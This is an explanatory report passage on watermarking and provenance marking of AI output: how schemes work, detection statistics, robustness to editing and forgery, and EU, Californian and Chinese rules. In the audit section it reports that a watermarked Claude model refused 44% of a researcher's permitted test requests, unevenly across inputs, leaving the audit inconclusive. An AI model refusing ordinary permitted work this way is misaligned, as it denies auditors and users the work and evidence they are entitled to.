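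Some critics object to how much political attention these instruments receive. The AI Safety Newsletter argued that safety frameworks were useful but no longer deserved most of the AI safety movement's political energy. Molavi Vasse'i and Udoh similarly argue that watermarking distracts from problems such as targeted political advertising. If legislators can deal with fake images and dangerous models at the same time, work on one barely conflicts with work on the other.

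### What divides the four views

Soft instruments may be a stage on the way to law, sufficient by themselves, empty without enforcement, or aimed at the wrong target. The choice between these views turns largely on six questions:

- Do marks survive ordinary editing and deliberate removal well enough for a standard to be worth enforcing?
- Can people find and understand the marks, and do they judge content better as a result?
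- Do companies keep their promises when keeping them costs money or a lead over rivals?
- Does disclosure change what developers do, or only what outsiders know?
- Do the instruments reach capable systems, including those that companies keep in-house, publish as open weights or set to work as agents?
- Do soft instruments bring binding law nearer, or give legislators a reason to put it off?

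## How AI output is marked and how a mark is detected

A digital image has plenty of fine detail that people can't see, so a program can hide a watermark by altering some of it. Text has hardly any such detail. Goedecke (2026), in *Text AI watermarks will always be trivial to remove*, points out that readers notice almost any change to a sentence. A provider could replace ordinary spaces with lookalike characters, but anyone could change them back. The main text watermarks are therefore added while the model is still selecting words.

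### How a language model picks its next token

A language model writes in tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. At each step it calculates a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given the text so far. After "The weather today was cold and", it might give "overcast" and "grey" high probabilities and "sugary" almost none. Sampling software then draws one token at random according to those probabilities and adds it to the text. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. At zero, the software always takes the most likely token.

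To add a watermark, the provider replaces some of the randomness in choosing each token with numbers calculated from a secret key and the previous few tokens. The same key and tokens always give the same numbers, but they look random to anyone without the key. A detector with the key can recalculate the numbers from the finished text, without the prompt or the model.

### Green lists

Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023), in *A Watermark for Large Language Models*, use those numbers to split the vocabulary. Before each token, the software does the following:

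1. It uses the previous token to seed a random number generator.
2. It divides the vocabulary into a green list and a red list. The green share is called γ (gamma), and is often one half.
3. It adds a fixed bonus, δ (delta), to the model's raw score for every green token.
4. It converts the scores to probabilities and draws a token as usual.

With a δ of 2, the bonus multiplies a green token's odds against a red one by about 7.4. If the two tokens were equally likely, the green token's chance would rise from 50% to 88%. But if the model gives a red token a 99.9% chance, that chance stays above 99%. In a simpler version, Kirchenbauer and colleagues banned red tokens altogether, which could stop a model from writing "Obama" after "Barack".

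The detector recreates the lists and counts the green tokens. Someone who knows nothing about the lists will use green tokens about as often as chance predicts. For a text of T tokens, of which G are green, the detection score is

z = (G − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ))

The top of the fraction is the number of green tokens beyond the number expected by chance. The bottom is the standard deviation, which measures how much that number normally varies in unmarked text.

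Suppose a text has 200 tokens, half the vocabulary is green, and the detector finds 122 green tokens. An unmarked text would have 100 on average, with a standard deviation of √50, or about 7.1. The surplus of 22 gives a z-score of about 3.1, and roughly one in a thousand unmarked texts would score that high.

The provider also has to choose the score that counts as a detection. For a false positive rate of 1%, the threshold is 2.33, so a 200-token text needs at least 117 green tokens to be flagged. If marked texts of that length average 122, some will fall below 117 by chance, and the detector will catch about 78% of marked texts. At 400 tokens, the expected surplus doubles to 44, but the standard deviation grows only to 10. The expected score is then 4.4, and the detector catches about 98%.

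A stricter threshold flags fewer innocent writers but misses more marked text. Kirchenbauer and colleagues use a threshold of 4, which gives about three false positives in 100,000. With the watermark in this example, that threshold would catch fewer than one in five texts of 200 tokens and about two in three of 400. Their watermark was much stronger. In 200-token texts from a small open model, it produced an average of 159.5 green tokens, and the detector caught 98.4% of them.

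The formula treats tokens as independent, which isn't quite true of real text. If a person keeps repeating a phrase that happens to contain a green token, the detector counts the same coincidence each time, so Kirchenbauer and colleagues suggest counting each repeated phrase only once. *Watermarking Diffusion Language Models* (2025) notes that the z-score produces more false positives in practice than the theory predicts. A provider that advertises a 1% false-positive rate should therefore have measured it on a large amount of human writing.

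### Aaronson's keyed randomness

The green-list method can make the writing worse because it changes the model's probabilities. While on leave at OpenAI in 2022, the theoretical computer scientist Scott Aaronson found a way to avoid this. He described the idea that November in *My AI Safety Lecture for UT Effective Altruism* and explained the exact rule on the podcast AXRP (2023).

Each candidate token has a probability p from the model and a number r between 0 and 1 from the key. The software picks the token with the largest value of r^(1/p).

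Say the model gives "overcast" a probability of 60% and "grey" 40%, and the key gives them r values of 0.5 and 0.7. Then "overcast" gets 0.5^(1/0.6), or about 0.32, and "grey" gets 0.7^(1/0.4), or about 0.41, so the software writes "grey". A word with a probability of 1% has its r raised to the hundredth power. Even an r of 0.9 becomes about 0.00003, so the word wins only when its r is extremely close to 1. Aaronson proved that if the r values are random, each token wins with exactly the probability p that the model gave it.

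The detector doesn't have the prompt, so it can't compute the probabilities, but it can recalculate r for every token. It adds up ln(1/(1 − r)), which averages 1 per token in unmarked text. A token with an r of 0.5 adds about 0.7, and one with an r of 0.99 adds about 4.6. Marked text scores higher because the rule tends to pick tokens with a high r.

Aaronson also worked out that the number of tokens needed for detection grows with 1/(entropy)² × log(1/error), where entropy measures how evenly the model spreads its probabilities over different tokens. Lowering the error rate requires relatively little extra text, but halving the entropy quadruples the length required. OpenAI's prototype needed a few hundred tokens.

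Sander, Chang and colleagues (2026) explain in *TextSeal* that, under the rule, the same prompt and key always produce the same answer, and the model can get stuck repeating itself. Their system, built at Meta, switches randomly between two keys to restore some variety.

OpenAI never deployed Aaronson's method. In *Theory and AI Alignment*, he says the company worried, among other things, that customers who disliked watermarking would leave for a competitor. Ng hoped a joint pledge would remove that commercial pressure.

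### SynthID-Text's tournament

Google did deploy a text watermark, which Dathathri, See and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs*, describe. Aaronson calls it "extremely similar" to his proposal, and Anthropic says Claude uses a version of it. SynthID-Text chooses each token through a knockout tournament:

1. The software combines the key with the last four tokens to make a seed.
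2. The seed gives every token in the vocabulary a 0 or a 1 for each round.
3. The software draws candidates according to the model's probabilities, and the same token can appear several times. A three-round tournament needs eight candidates.
4. The candidates meet in random pairs. In each pair, the one with the higher score for that round wins, and the software breaks ties at random.
5. The winners meet in the next round, with new scores, until one token remains. That token goes into the text.

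Dathathri and colleagues generally use 30 rounds. Drawing the candidates one by one would then take more than a billion draws per token, but the software can calculate the winner's probabilities directly.

A single round shows how the method leaves a trace. Suppose "overcast" and "grey" are equally likely, and the key gives "overcast" a 1 and "grey" a 0. "Overcast" wins unless both candidates are "grey", so its chance rises to 75%. After a different four tokens, the key may give the opposite scores, and its chance then falls to 25%. When the two words have equal scores, its chance stays at 50%. Averaged over all four combinations of scores, its chance is still 50%, but in 62.5% of cases the winning word has a score of 1.

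To detect the mark, the software averages the 0s and 1s for the tokens in a text. Unmarked text should average about 0.5, because its scores behave like fair coin tosses if the bits are independent, as *Simultaneous Inference for Watermark Proportions in LLM-Generated Text* (2026) shows. A text of 200 tokens scored over 30 rounds gives 6,000 tosses, and only about 1% of unmarked texts that long would average more than 0.515. Later rounds add less evidence than early ones, because each round uses up some of the available randomness.

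It isn't clear which method is easiest to detect, because each company's tests favoured its own. Dathathri and colleagues found that SynthID-Text was easier to detect than Aaronson's rule at the same text length, especially when the model's choices were more predictable. Sander and colleagues found that their improved version of Aaronson's rule was easier to detect than SynthID-Text.

### What "distortion-free" means

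A watermark is distortion-free if, on average over all possible keys, every token keeps the probability the model gave it. Aaronson's rule and the two-candidate tournament meet this definition, but the green-list method doesn't. SynthID-Text also has a setting with more than two candidates per match, which makes the mark stronger but distorts the probabilities.

The watermark preserves the model's word probabilities only on average over all possible keys, and a provider may use the same key many times. A given key always favours the same words after the same four tokens, so the bias repeats if those tokens recur in an answer. Dathathri and colleagues therefore switch the watermark off whenever a sequence recurs within an answer, which protects the probabilities of the answer as a whole. Someone who asks the same question many times will still get somewhat less varied answers. Google could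 make the software remember sequences across several answers, but this would weaken the mark and take more computation. *Distortion-free Watermarks are not Truly Distortion-free under Watermark Key Collisions* (2024) argues that existing schemes must eventually reuse a key, so the strongest guarantee, which covers any number of answers, fails.

The best evidence on whether watermarking lowers the quality of answers comes from a live test of Google's Gemini chatbot. Google sent a random share of users' questions to a watermarked model and an equal share to an unwatermarked one, then compared ratings across about 20 million answers. The thumbs-up rate differed by 0.01% and the thumbs-down rate by 0.02%, both well within what chance would produce. These ratings are a crude measure, so the test is stronger evidence against a loss that ordinary users would notice than against a small loss on difficult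 tasks.

Closer comparisons had similar results. Dathathri and colleagues had people compare a small open model's marked and unmarked answers to 3,000 questions, and the raters showed no significant preference on correctness, helpfulness or three other qualities. Sander and colleagues found no perceptible difference in 6,000 comparisons across five languages. Anthropic also reports no effect on Claude in internal tests, but gives no figures.

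Companies with their own watermarks ran all of these tests. The mathematical proofs don't depend on anyone's honesty, but an outsider would struggle to repeat the quality tests on a model like Claude. Desyatirikov (2026) notes in *Watermark Claims Under Test* that doing so would require the same model without its watermark.

### Why facts, code and light edits carry little signal

All three methods need the model to have a real choice about what to write next. If Claude has written "Isaac Newton's most famous work was called Principia", the next word has to be "Mathematica", so the key can't affect it. Aaronson's example is a list of the first 200 prime numbers, where the only freedom might be in the spacing. Google also warns that its watermark is less effective on factual answers.

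In the green-list example, suppose the text is more predictable and the surplus drops from 22 green tokens per 200 to 11. The expected z then falls to about 1.6, and the text has to be 800 tokens long to bring z back to 3.1. Kirchenbauer and colleagues found that most of the texts their detector missed were predictable, typically passages the model had memorised and copied from human writing.

Code has the same problem, because changing a token can break the program. Anthropic says code generally carries less of the watermark than other writing, although comments and arbitrary names leave some room for it. A working cyberattack tool is therefore among the outputs that text watermarks mark least reliably, and among the most dangerous that a capable system can write.

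A light edit carries little signal because the model chooses few of the words, as when someone asks Claude to correct only the grammar of an essay. Human text around a marked passage also dilutes the signal. If the 200-token text from the example sits inside a 1,000-token essay, the surplus is still 22 but the standard deviation rises to about 16, so z falls to 1.4. Sander and colleagues address this by searching for marked stretches within a document, and their detector still found marked text when ten times as much other text surrounded it.

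This difficulty may grow as models improve. Dathathri and colleagues note that larger and more advanced models tend to have fewer likely choices for the next word, and that training on human feedback can narrow those choices further. According to Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content*, several older Claude models also may not carry the mark reliably if a developer changes the temperature or similar sampling settings.

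### Images, audio and video

A watermark can be added to a finished image because some pixels can be changed without noticeably altering the picture. Goedecke's simplest example is a rule that twenty particular pixels always share a colour. Practical systems spread a much fainter pattern over the whole image. Developers often train two neural networks together, one to add the pattern and the other to find it. During training they crop, compress and blur the marked images so that the detector learns to find the pattern after ordinary handling.

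Audio watermarks make changes too slight for people to hear. One method converts the sound into a spectrogram (a picture of its frequencies over time), adds the watermark there and converts the result back into sound. Video watermarks can mark individual frames, so a short clip still contains the signal.

In 2022 Aaronson hoped to mark images in the model's representation of what a picture shows, because he thought marks in the pixels were too easy to remove. He didn't yet know whether this would work.

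### How C2PA signs and checks a record

A C2PA record sits in the file's metadata and leaves the picture or sound unchanged. The software that makes an image calculates a hash, a short string of characters that will almost certainly be different if anyone alters the file. It puts the hash into a manifest along with statements about the image, such as which AI system made it and when. It then signs the manifest with the company's private key and attaches a certificate, in which another organisation vouches that the key belongs to that company.

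To check the file, a program recalculates the hash and compares it with the one in the manifest. It also tests the signature with the public key in the certificate and checks whether the certificate comes from a trusted issuer. If someone has altered the image without adding a new manifest, the hashes won't match. Editing software that supports C2PA can add its own signed manifest with a reference to the earlier one, which gives the file a history.

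Anyone can make these checks, because the public key can test a signature but can't create one. The text watermarks described above use the same secret key to add the mark and to find it. In his AXRP interview, Aaronson said he didn't know how to build a version with separate keys. Providers keep the text key secret, so outsiders usually have to ask the provider to check a text.

A valid signature proves who signed the record and that nobody has changed the file since, but not that the record is true or complete. For example, if someone uses a camera that signs its photos to photograph an AI image on a screen, the new file will have a genuine record from that camera.

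### What a positive and a negative result prove

A detector finds Claude's watermark in a passage when the word choices match Claude's key better than chance would easily explain. Anthropic says a match shows only that Claude was probably involved at some point, and can't distinguish text Claude wrote from text Claude heavily edited. If a person writes an essay in Polish and Claude translates it, the English version carries the mark throughout, because Claude chose every English word.

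The reliability of a positive result depends on what share of the texts being checked is watermarked. Suppose a school checks 1,000 answers of 200 tokens each, 50 of them written by a watermarked model, using the 1% threshold from the green-list example. The detector catches about 39 of the 50 and wrongly flags about 10 of the other 950, so roughly one flagged pupil in five is innocent. If only ten answers came from the model, more than half of the flagged pupils would be innocent. A school that wants to punish anyone needs a much stricter threshold, which requires longer texts.

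A negative result proves less than a positive one. A person may have written the text, but it may also have come from an open-weight model with no watermark or from another company's model, since each company has its own key. A watermark can also go undetected if the text is too short or too predictable, or if someone has rewritten it. A missing C2PA record is equally weak evidence, since most files never had one.

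A negative result from someone without the key is weaker still, as Desyatirikov found in September 2026 when auditing Claude Fable 5.1, which Anthropic says is watermarked. The audit used a published test in which the model copies some digits and then chooses one of four words. A watermark should make the model's preferences among the words shift with the digits. The test detected no watermark in any of ten configurations.

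Desyatirikov then showed on an open model how a test could miss a watermark. If the software treats digits in the prompt as a sequence it has already used, it switches the watermark off at the point the test measures. A redesigned test found a shift in Fable and none in two Claude models that Anthropic listed as unmarked at the time. But Fable refused 44% of the requests, and refused more often for some digits than others, which broke the audit's rules and left the result inconclusive. An open model with no watermark produced a shift of the same size. After Anthropic began marking the two other Claude models, one of them showed a shift like Fable's without refusing any requests, which makes a watermark the more likely explanation.

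## Do marks survive editing and deliberate removal?

People shorten, correct, rephrase and translate a model's text, so a detector often has to work on an altered version. The best public evidence on how well text marks hold up comes from OpenAI's tests of its text watermark, textGrain. In *Our approach to EU text provenance rules*, OpenAI calls text watermarking and detection "early technologies with significant limitations".

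### OpenAI's tests of textGrain

textGrain is a cross between the green-list method and Aaronson's rule, as Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee (2026) explain in *textGrain watermarking is harder to detect*. For each token, the key sorts the vocabulary into blocks and fills a table with scores, one row per block. The software picks a column at random and makes the blocks that score well in that column more likely. On average these shifts cancel out, so the mark is distortion-free. An "entropy budget" limits how much of the model's own randomness the key can replace. Two people who ask the same question can therefore still get different answers. The budget also weakens the mark, because a detector can only find whatever influence the key had.

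OpenAI set its detector to a false positive rate of 1%. According to Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change*, the detector found the mark in about 80% of 200-token passages (roughly 150 words) on psychology and about 95% of 400-token ones (roughly 300 words). For mathematics, OpenAI said only that detection was "substantially lower". Changing a quarter of the words reduced the detection rate to 17%, and rewording or translating a text mostly removes the signal.

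Even in untouched text, detectors find marks slightly less often than the simple formula in the last section suggests. By that formula, a detector that finds a mark 80% of the time at 200 tokens should find it about 98% of the time at 400. The shortfall is probably because passages differ in how much choice of wording they leave the model, and extra length helps less when the wording is predictable.

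### Why changing a quarter of the words does so much damage

The green-list example from the last section illustrates the fall, although its numbers are not OpenAI's. There, the detector caught 78% of marked 200-token texts at a 1% false positive rate. Suppose that each token's mark depends on the two tokens before it, and that someone changes a quarter of the tokens at random. A token still counts as evidence only if it and both of its predecessors are unchanged, which has a probability of 0.75³, or about 42%. The surplus of green tokens drops from 22 to about 9, the expected z-score drops from 3.1 to 1.3, and the detector catches about 15% of the texts.

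Real systems use more of the preceding tokens. Dao, Wu and colleagues (2026) note in *Are AI Watermarks Valid?* that textGrain uses the previous four, as SynthID does. Five tokens in a row then have to survive, which leaves 24% of the signal, and detection in the example falls to about 6%.

OpenAI's 17% is better than that, possibly because edits tend to come in clumps. If a person replaces one block of 50 tokens and leaves the other 150 alone, only the block and the four tokens after it lose their signal. About 73% of the signal survives, and the detector still catches 48% of the texts. The same amount of editing can bring detection down to 6% if the changes fall in different places, so a robustness figure means little unless the tester also explains how the edits were spread.

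Length can make up for some of the loss. If 42% of the signal is left, a text has to be about 5.6 times as long to reach its old score, because the noise grows only with the square root of the length. In the example, an edited text of 1,100 tokens would be as easy to detect as an unedited one of 200. An edit that would hide the mark in an email may therefore leave it detectable in a long report.

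*Watermarks Without Verification* (2026) records that Anthropic has assured users that Claude's mark survives light editing but not a complete rewrite. OpenAI's results are compatible with this, but much of what people do with AI text falls between those extremes.

### Whether a better detector would help

Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee derived how much text a detector needs to find a watermark after people have edited the text. The amount depends on ε, the share of tokens that still carry the mark, and Δ, the chance that the model chooses a token other than its most likely one. In textGrain's default set-up, the amount grows in proportion to 1/(ε²Δ²), so halving either ε or Δ makes the required text about four times as long. With Aaronson's rule and the best possible detector, the growth is closer to 1/(ε²Δ), so halving Δ only doubles the required length.

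This helps explain the result on mathematics, where predictable wording makes Δ small before anyone edits the text. *Low-Entropy Watermark Detection via Bayes' Rule Derived Detector* (Huang, Su and colleagues, 2025) also identifies code and mathematics as hard to mark.

OpenAI's fairly simple detector already matches the best possible scaling for the default set-up. Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee show that a more elaborate detector would miss fewer texts when a fixed share of the tokens still carries the mark, but OpenAI would have to change the watermark itself to avoid the 1/(ε²Δ²) requirement. Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee also constructed a toy scheme that uses the same amount of the model's randomness as textGrain and remains detectable in some cases where textGrain isn't. The weakness therefore comes from textGrain's particular design and isn't an inevitable result of preserving variety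 in the answers.

Stronger marks may already exist. On 2 December 2026 the French AI company Mistral published a watermark called Keyrings and a detector called TextOrca. *Keyrings and TextOrca* reports that, in Mistral's own comparison, the pair detected 91–95% of marked 256-token responses at a false positive target of 0.1% and outperformed comparable versions of textGrain and SynthID-Text. That target is ten times as strict as the one OpenAI reported.

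Those responses had not been edited. If editing left 42% of the signal, as in the illustration, the 93% detection rate at that threshold would fall to about 12%. Allowing a false positive rate of 1% would raise detection to about 34%, which is twice OpenAI's figure but would still miss most of the edited texts.

### The impossibility theorem

Engineers can improve on these numbers, but there is a limit to what they can achieve against someone who is determined to remove a mark. Zhang, Edelman and colleagues (2023) proved this in *Watermarks in the Sand*. They call a watermark strong if no attacker with realistic computing power can erase it without making the content significantly worse. Strong watermarks are impossible, they show, under two assumptions:

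- The attacker can judge quality, meaning whether a changed answer still responds to the prompt as well as the original did.
- The attacker can make small random changes that have a fair chance of preserving quality, and enough such changes can lead from one good answer to practically any other.

In the proof, a text goes through a long series of small changes that never lower its quality. By the end, it is close to a random pick from all the good answers to the prompt, whatever the starting text was, so it no longer has any connection with the secret key. A usable detector rarely flags text unconnected with its key, since otherwise it would often flag human writing. It will therefore rarely flag the changed text.

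The argument doesn't depend on how the watermark works. It applies to images as well as text, and the attacker doesn't need the key. Zhang and colleagues also removed three existing text watermarks in experiments, with only minor losses of quality. They expect their assumptions to become easier to satisfy as AI improves, partly because better models are better judges of quality.

Defenders of watermarking can reply that most people never try to remove a mark. This is a good reason to keep marks for purposes such as filtering AI text out of training data, where few people gain by hiding it. It is a weaker defence of text marks in general, because OpenAI's 17% figure doesn't depend on why people edit. A student who rewords a quarter of an essay to make it sound more natural damages the mark as much as one who makes the same changes to avoid detection.

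The second assumption is also open to challenge. A small random change will often break a computer program, and the program may have few good versions close to one another, so the chain could get stuck. But when a text has few good versions, the key also has little influence over the wording, so the theorem is least convincing for the kinds of output where text watermarks are weakest anyway.

A more practical reply is that the theorem doesn't establish how much effort removal takes. An attack that needs hours of computing might deter a casual liar, though not an intelligence service. This reply is weaker for short texts, because paraphrasing is easy and defeated the detector every time in the small trial by Nemecek and colleagues. It is stronger for images, where casual edits do less damage to the mark.

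### Images

Developers train image watermarks to withstand ordinary handling, and the marks are very easy to detect in unedited images. Dao and colleagues tested three published schemes, Tree-Ring, Stable Signature and VideoSeal, and detected practically every marked image at a nominal false positive rate of 1%.

Deliberate attacks have been much more successful at removing marks than ordinary handling. Shamshad, Bakr and colleagues (2025), who won a watermark removal contest at the 2024 NeurIPS machine learning conference, reported removing 95.7% of the marks with a negligible effect on image quality. Kassis and Hengartner (2025), in *UnMarker*, attacked several schemes without feedback from a detector and reduced the detection rate of even the most resistant one to 43%.

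These results come from research schemes and don't transfer directly to a commercial mark such as SynthID. But they fit the theorem, which gives no reason to expect a commercial mark to be an exception. A watermark can therefore help to identify an AI-generated image that people have shared without trying to remove the mark, but its absence is only weak evidence that an image isn't AI-generated if somebody had a motive to remove it.

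### Forgery

A forger makes human writing look as though a particular model produced it. Forgery could discredit a genuine document, get an honest student into trouble, or let someone blame an AI company for text its model did not generate.

A team at ETH Zürich stripped text watermarks about 85% of the time and forged them about 80% of the time, according to MIT Technology Review's *It's easy to tamper with watermarks from AI-generated text* (2024). Soheil Feizi, who runs an AI reliability lab at the University of Maryland and wasn't involved in the work, said it showed that the problem also affects the most advanced chatbots. Nikola Jovanović, a doctoral student at ETH Zürich, still considered watermarks the most promising way to detect AI content.

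Marks that depend on a longer stretch of preceding text are harder to forge but easier to remove, according to Dao and colleagues' summary of earlier research. If each token's mark depends on only one earlier token, 56% of the signal survives in the illustration, and the detector catches 28% of the edited texts instead of 6%. But such a short context also produces patterns that recur often, which makes them easier to learn and imitate. textGrain and SynthID use four preceding tokens, giving up some resistance to editing for some protection against forgery.

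Whatever the choice of window, any mark that survives light editing will also survive the insertion of the word "not". If someone reverses the meaning of a paragraph that Claude wrote, a detector may still correctly find Claude's mark, and a reader may then blame Claude for the altered claim. A signed C2PA record would expose the change, but it is much easier to lose than the mark.

### What a flag is worth after editing

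The school in the last section had 1,000 essays to check, 50 of them AI-written and marked. With an 80% detection rate and a 1% false positive rate, the detector flags about 50 essays, about 40 of them correctly. If the students who used AI edit their essays enough to lower the detection rate to 17%, the detector flags only about 8 of their essays and still flags about 10 human-written ones. More than half of the accused students are then innocent, and about 42 AI-written essays go undetected.

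Editing removes most of the correct accusations but leaves the number of false ones unchanged, and the students with the most to hide are likely to edit most. It also makes a clean result almost useless. Before the check, each essay had a 5% chance of being AI-written. If the detector finds nothing, that chance drops to about 1% when the detector catches 80% of AI-written essays, but only to about 4% when it catches 17%. Srinivasan doubts that even a 1% false positive rate is good enough for education, and this example supports that doubt.

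The real false positive rate may also be higher than 1%. A provider normally proves its rate as an average over all possible keys, but it uses only one key. In an example from Dao and colleagues, nine keys in ten never flag human writing and the tenth flags 10% of it. The average is 1%, but a provider that drew the tenth key would wrongly flag human writing ten times as often as it advertised.

A bad key can arise because human texts share many word sequences. If a green-list mark uses one preceding token, "the" comes before a large share of nouns, so a key that happens to put many common nouns on the green list after "the" will raise the score of almost any English text. Using four preceding tokens largely avoids this in ordinary prose, but not in repetitive material such as code, where the same licence notice may appear in thousands of files.

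Dao and colleagues measured the problem by testing 1,000 keys for each watermark on 12 collections of text. textGrain's detector isn't public, so they rebuilt the watermark from OpenAI's technical report. The rebuilt version's false positive rate averaged about 1%, but on the worst collection it exceeded 1.5% for 4.5% of keys and 2% for a few. At a 2% rate, the school would flag 19 human essays instead of about 10, along with the 8 edited AI essays.

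SynthID did far worse on code. Its main detector has no formula for the false positive rate, so the provider has to set the threshold by testing samples of unmarked text. Dao and colleagues set it on ordinary web pages, where it worked as intended. On Python code, the detector flagged over a third of the unmarked files, averaged across watermarking keys. In a programming course with 950 honest students, that would mean more than 300 false accusations. Dao and colleagues couldn't confirm whether Google uses this version of the detector or how it sets the threshold. A provider that also calibrated on code could presumably avoid the worst of these errors, but no sample can cover every kind of writing that people will submit.

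Image watermarks have the same weakness. When Dao and colleagues set thresholds using everyday photographs and then tested them on chest X-rays, the number of bad Tree-Ring keys rose almost tenfold.

For marks with a proven average false-positive rate, they recommend a much stricter threshold. A provider that wants to promise a rate of 1% would run its detector at 0.0025%, making it very unlikely to have drawn a bad key. None of the keys they tested then exceeded 1.5%. On 1,000-token passages, textGrain's detection rate stayed at 99.9%, and the rate for Aaronson's rule fell from 98.6% to 95.3%.

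The stricter threshold reduces detection much more for short texts. In the green-list example, it would catch about one in six untouched 200-token texts and almost none of the edited ones. A school could make its accusations reliable this way, but it would miss most students who hand in a short edited answer. The correction doesn't work for SynthID's main detector because it requires a proven average rate, which that detector lacks.

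### What would settle the question

The most valuable evidence about ordinary use would come from a trial in which researchers give watermarked text to students, journalists and office workers, let them revise it as they normally would, and run the detector on the final versions. The researchers should report results by length, subject and language, along with the actual key's false positive rate on human writing of the same kind. Rijo reports that OpenAI plans to release textGrain as open source, which would let outsiders do much of this work.

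If a detector found, say, four in five finished texts of 400 tokens, with a measured false positive rate below 0.1%, governments would have good reason to enforce a common robustness standard. If the detection rate stayed near 17%, text marks would mainly identify people who paste a model's answer without changing it. The marks could still help estimate how much unedited AI text is in circulation, but they would be a poor basis for punishing anyone.

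Another trial could show that the impossibility theorem's assumptions fail for some kinds of content, but it can't overturn the theorem itself. The open question about deliberate removal is how much time and money an attacker needs and how much quality the content loses. An independent body could measure this with a prize contest on the marks that companies use, with fresh keys and separate results for text, images, audio and video. The contest should also offer prizes for forgeries, because a company could otherwise score well on removal by making its mark easier to fake.

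## Can people check the marks, and do labels change what they believe?

A watermark helps a reader only if somebody can run the right detector, and a label helps only if people notice it and judge the content differently. The EU, California and China now have marking laws, so we can compare what companies must do with what they deliver. Psychologists have tested how labels affect belief, and their results are less encouraging than lawmakers assume.

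### What the EU code asks of providers

Article 50 of the AI Act requires marks to be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable, as far as that is technically feasible. The experts who wrote the June 2026 code decided that no single technique has all four qualities, so providers that sign it generally have to combine two. According to the law firm Gleiss Lutz's *New EU Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, the first is an imperceptible watermark in everything the system generates or alters. The second is signed, time-stamped metadata in formats that can hold it, such as images and videos. Plain text can't hold metadata, so it needs only the watermark. Providers may also log outputs, or store fingerprints (short codes calculated from the content) and look for matches later, but neither method is sufficient on its own under the code.

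The code treats text of fewer than 200 tokens, or roughly 150 words, more leniently, but lawyers disagree about how much more. According to Freshfields' *EU AI Act Unpacked #33* (2026), the code requires no watermark in such short text, while Gleiss Lutz says a watermark is still required but can be less reliable. Some threshold makes sense because detectors miss many short texts even when nobody has edited them. But most social media posts, product reviews and text messages are shorter than 150 words, as are many phishing emails.

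Article 50 of the Act, which Certifico's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026) reproduces, contains further exemptions. A provider need not mark output when its system only assists with standard editing or doesn't substantially change the user's input. Systems that the law authorises for detecting or prosecuting crime are also exempt. The makers of an obviously satirical or fictional deepfake must still disclose it, but can do so in a way that doesn't spoil the work, for instance in the credits.

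A publisher that wants to use the editorial exemption for text needs a policy that names the responsible person and describes how staff review AI-written material. It doesn't have to keep a record of each review, so the exemption is easy to use and hard for an outsider to question.

Stan (2026), in *Claude watermark marks more than the EU AI Act asks*, points out that Claude's watermark also goes into text Claude has only proofread, which the Act exempts, yet the rules let a publisher print an article written entirely by AI without a label. Some of Anthropic's customers are angry that the watermark is added to proofread text. Edwards (2026), in *Watermarks, Watermarks Everywhere, and not a Stop to Think*, describes fiction writers who fear for their reputations, and a developer, Guillaume Meyer, who released a tool for removing the mark because he dislikes Anthropic's approach.

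Edwards, a law professor, sides with Anthropic. The exemption lets providers leave lightly edited text unmarked but doesn't forbid them to mark it. The complaint is also weak for proofreading, which leaves little watermark signal in the text. It is stronger for a novelist who has Claude translate a finished book, because a reader who finds the mark might assume that Claude invented the story.

### Who can run a detector, and which one

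A provider that signs the code must also give people a way to detect its marks. It can publish a specification that others build on, release software or run an online service. The provider must explain the detector's results clearly and delete whatever people submit as soon as the check is over. Use is normally free, but a provider with fewer than one million monthly users may charge a reasonable fee to anyone who makes unusually many requests, if the detector is expensive to run. Regulators, police, journalists, fact-checkers, independent researchers and civil society groups always get free and unlimited access.

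It is unclear how far a company may restrict access to its text detector. Gleiss Lutz says a company may limit access to verified experts where a watermark is less reliable, as the code allows for very short texts. Under that reading, anyone should be able to check a 2,000-word article. PLMJ's *Code of Conduct on the transparency of AI-generated content* (2026) describes the restriction more broadly and gives watermark detection in free-form text as its example, which would let a provider reserve nearly all text detection for specialists. The biggest text providers currently act as though this broader reading were correct.

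Even an open detector is of limited use if a reader doesn't know which one to open. Hof (2026), in *AI watermarking has a decentralisation problem*, imagines a hundred companies that each host the same open model and each mark its output with their own key. Someone who comes across a suspicious post would have to try a hundred detectors. The code therefore gives signatories until 2 February 2027 to make their watermark detectors interoperable. Freshfields lists four ways to do it:

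- a common interface that sends a query to the right provider's detector;
- a "signpost" in the content, which anyone can read and which identifies the detector to use;
- one shared detector, run by a group of signatories and open to other companies;
- any other method that works about as well.

A common interface that tries all hundred detectors would produce more false matches than a single detector. If each detector wrongly flags 1% of human writing and their errors are independent, a human-written essay has a 63% chance of at least one false match. To bring the combined rate down to 1%, each provider would need a rate of about 0.01%. In the green-list example from earlier sections, that would reduce detection of unedited 200-token texts from 78% to about 25%.

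A signpost avoids the problem because the reader runs only one detector. It suits images, which have room for a second mark. In plain text, if everyone can read the signpost, everyone can also delete it or copy it into something a person wrote. Interoperability will therefore probably come to images well before text.

Signing the code doesn't prove that a company complies. According to PLMJ, until common benchmarks exist, signatories test their marks against internal benchmarks and industry practice and report the results. Garina (2026), in *The EU's AI Transparency Code of Practice, Explained*, expects much to depend on how national authorities judge those results. A company that falls short risks a fine under the Act, but the authority must first decide how good a mark needs to be.

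### California and China

California's AI Transparency Act began to apply on 2 August 2026, the same day as Article 50. It covers images, video and audio, but not text, from generative AI providers with more than a million monthly users. These providers must put a hidden disclosure in their output, let users add a visible one, and run a free public detector. The penalty is $5,000 per violation, and each day counts as a separate violation. The law extends to large platforms in 2027. Edwards notes that they must then stop stripping provenance data from what their users post, "to the extent technically feasible".

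China moved earlier, with its *Measures for Labelling AI-Generated Synthetic Content*, in force since 1 September 2025. Providers must add a visible label and a hidden one in the file's metadata. Platforms must check for the hidden label and, if they find it, tell viewers that the content is AI-generated. If they find no label but the user declares that AI made the content, they say that it may be AI-generated. If there is neither a label nor a declaration but the platform's own tools detect signs of AI, they call it suspected AI content. Users can ask a provider for a copy without the visible label if they accept responsibility for labelling it, and the provider must keep a record for at least six months.

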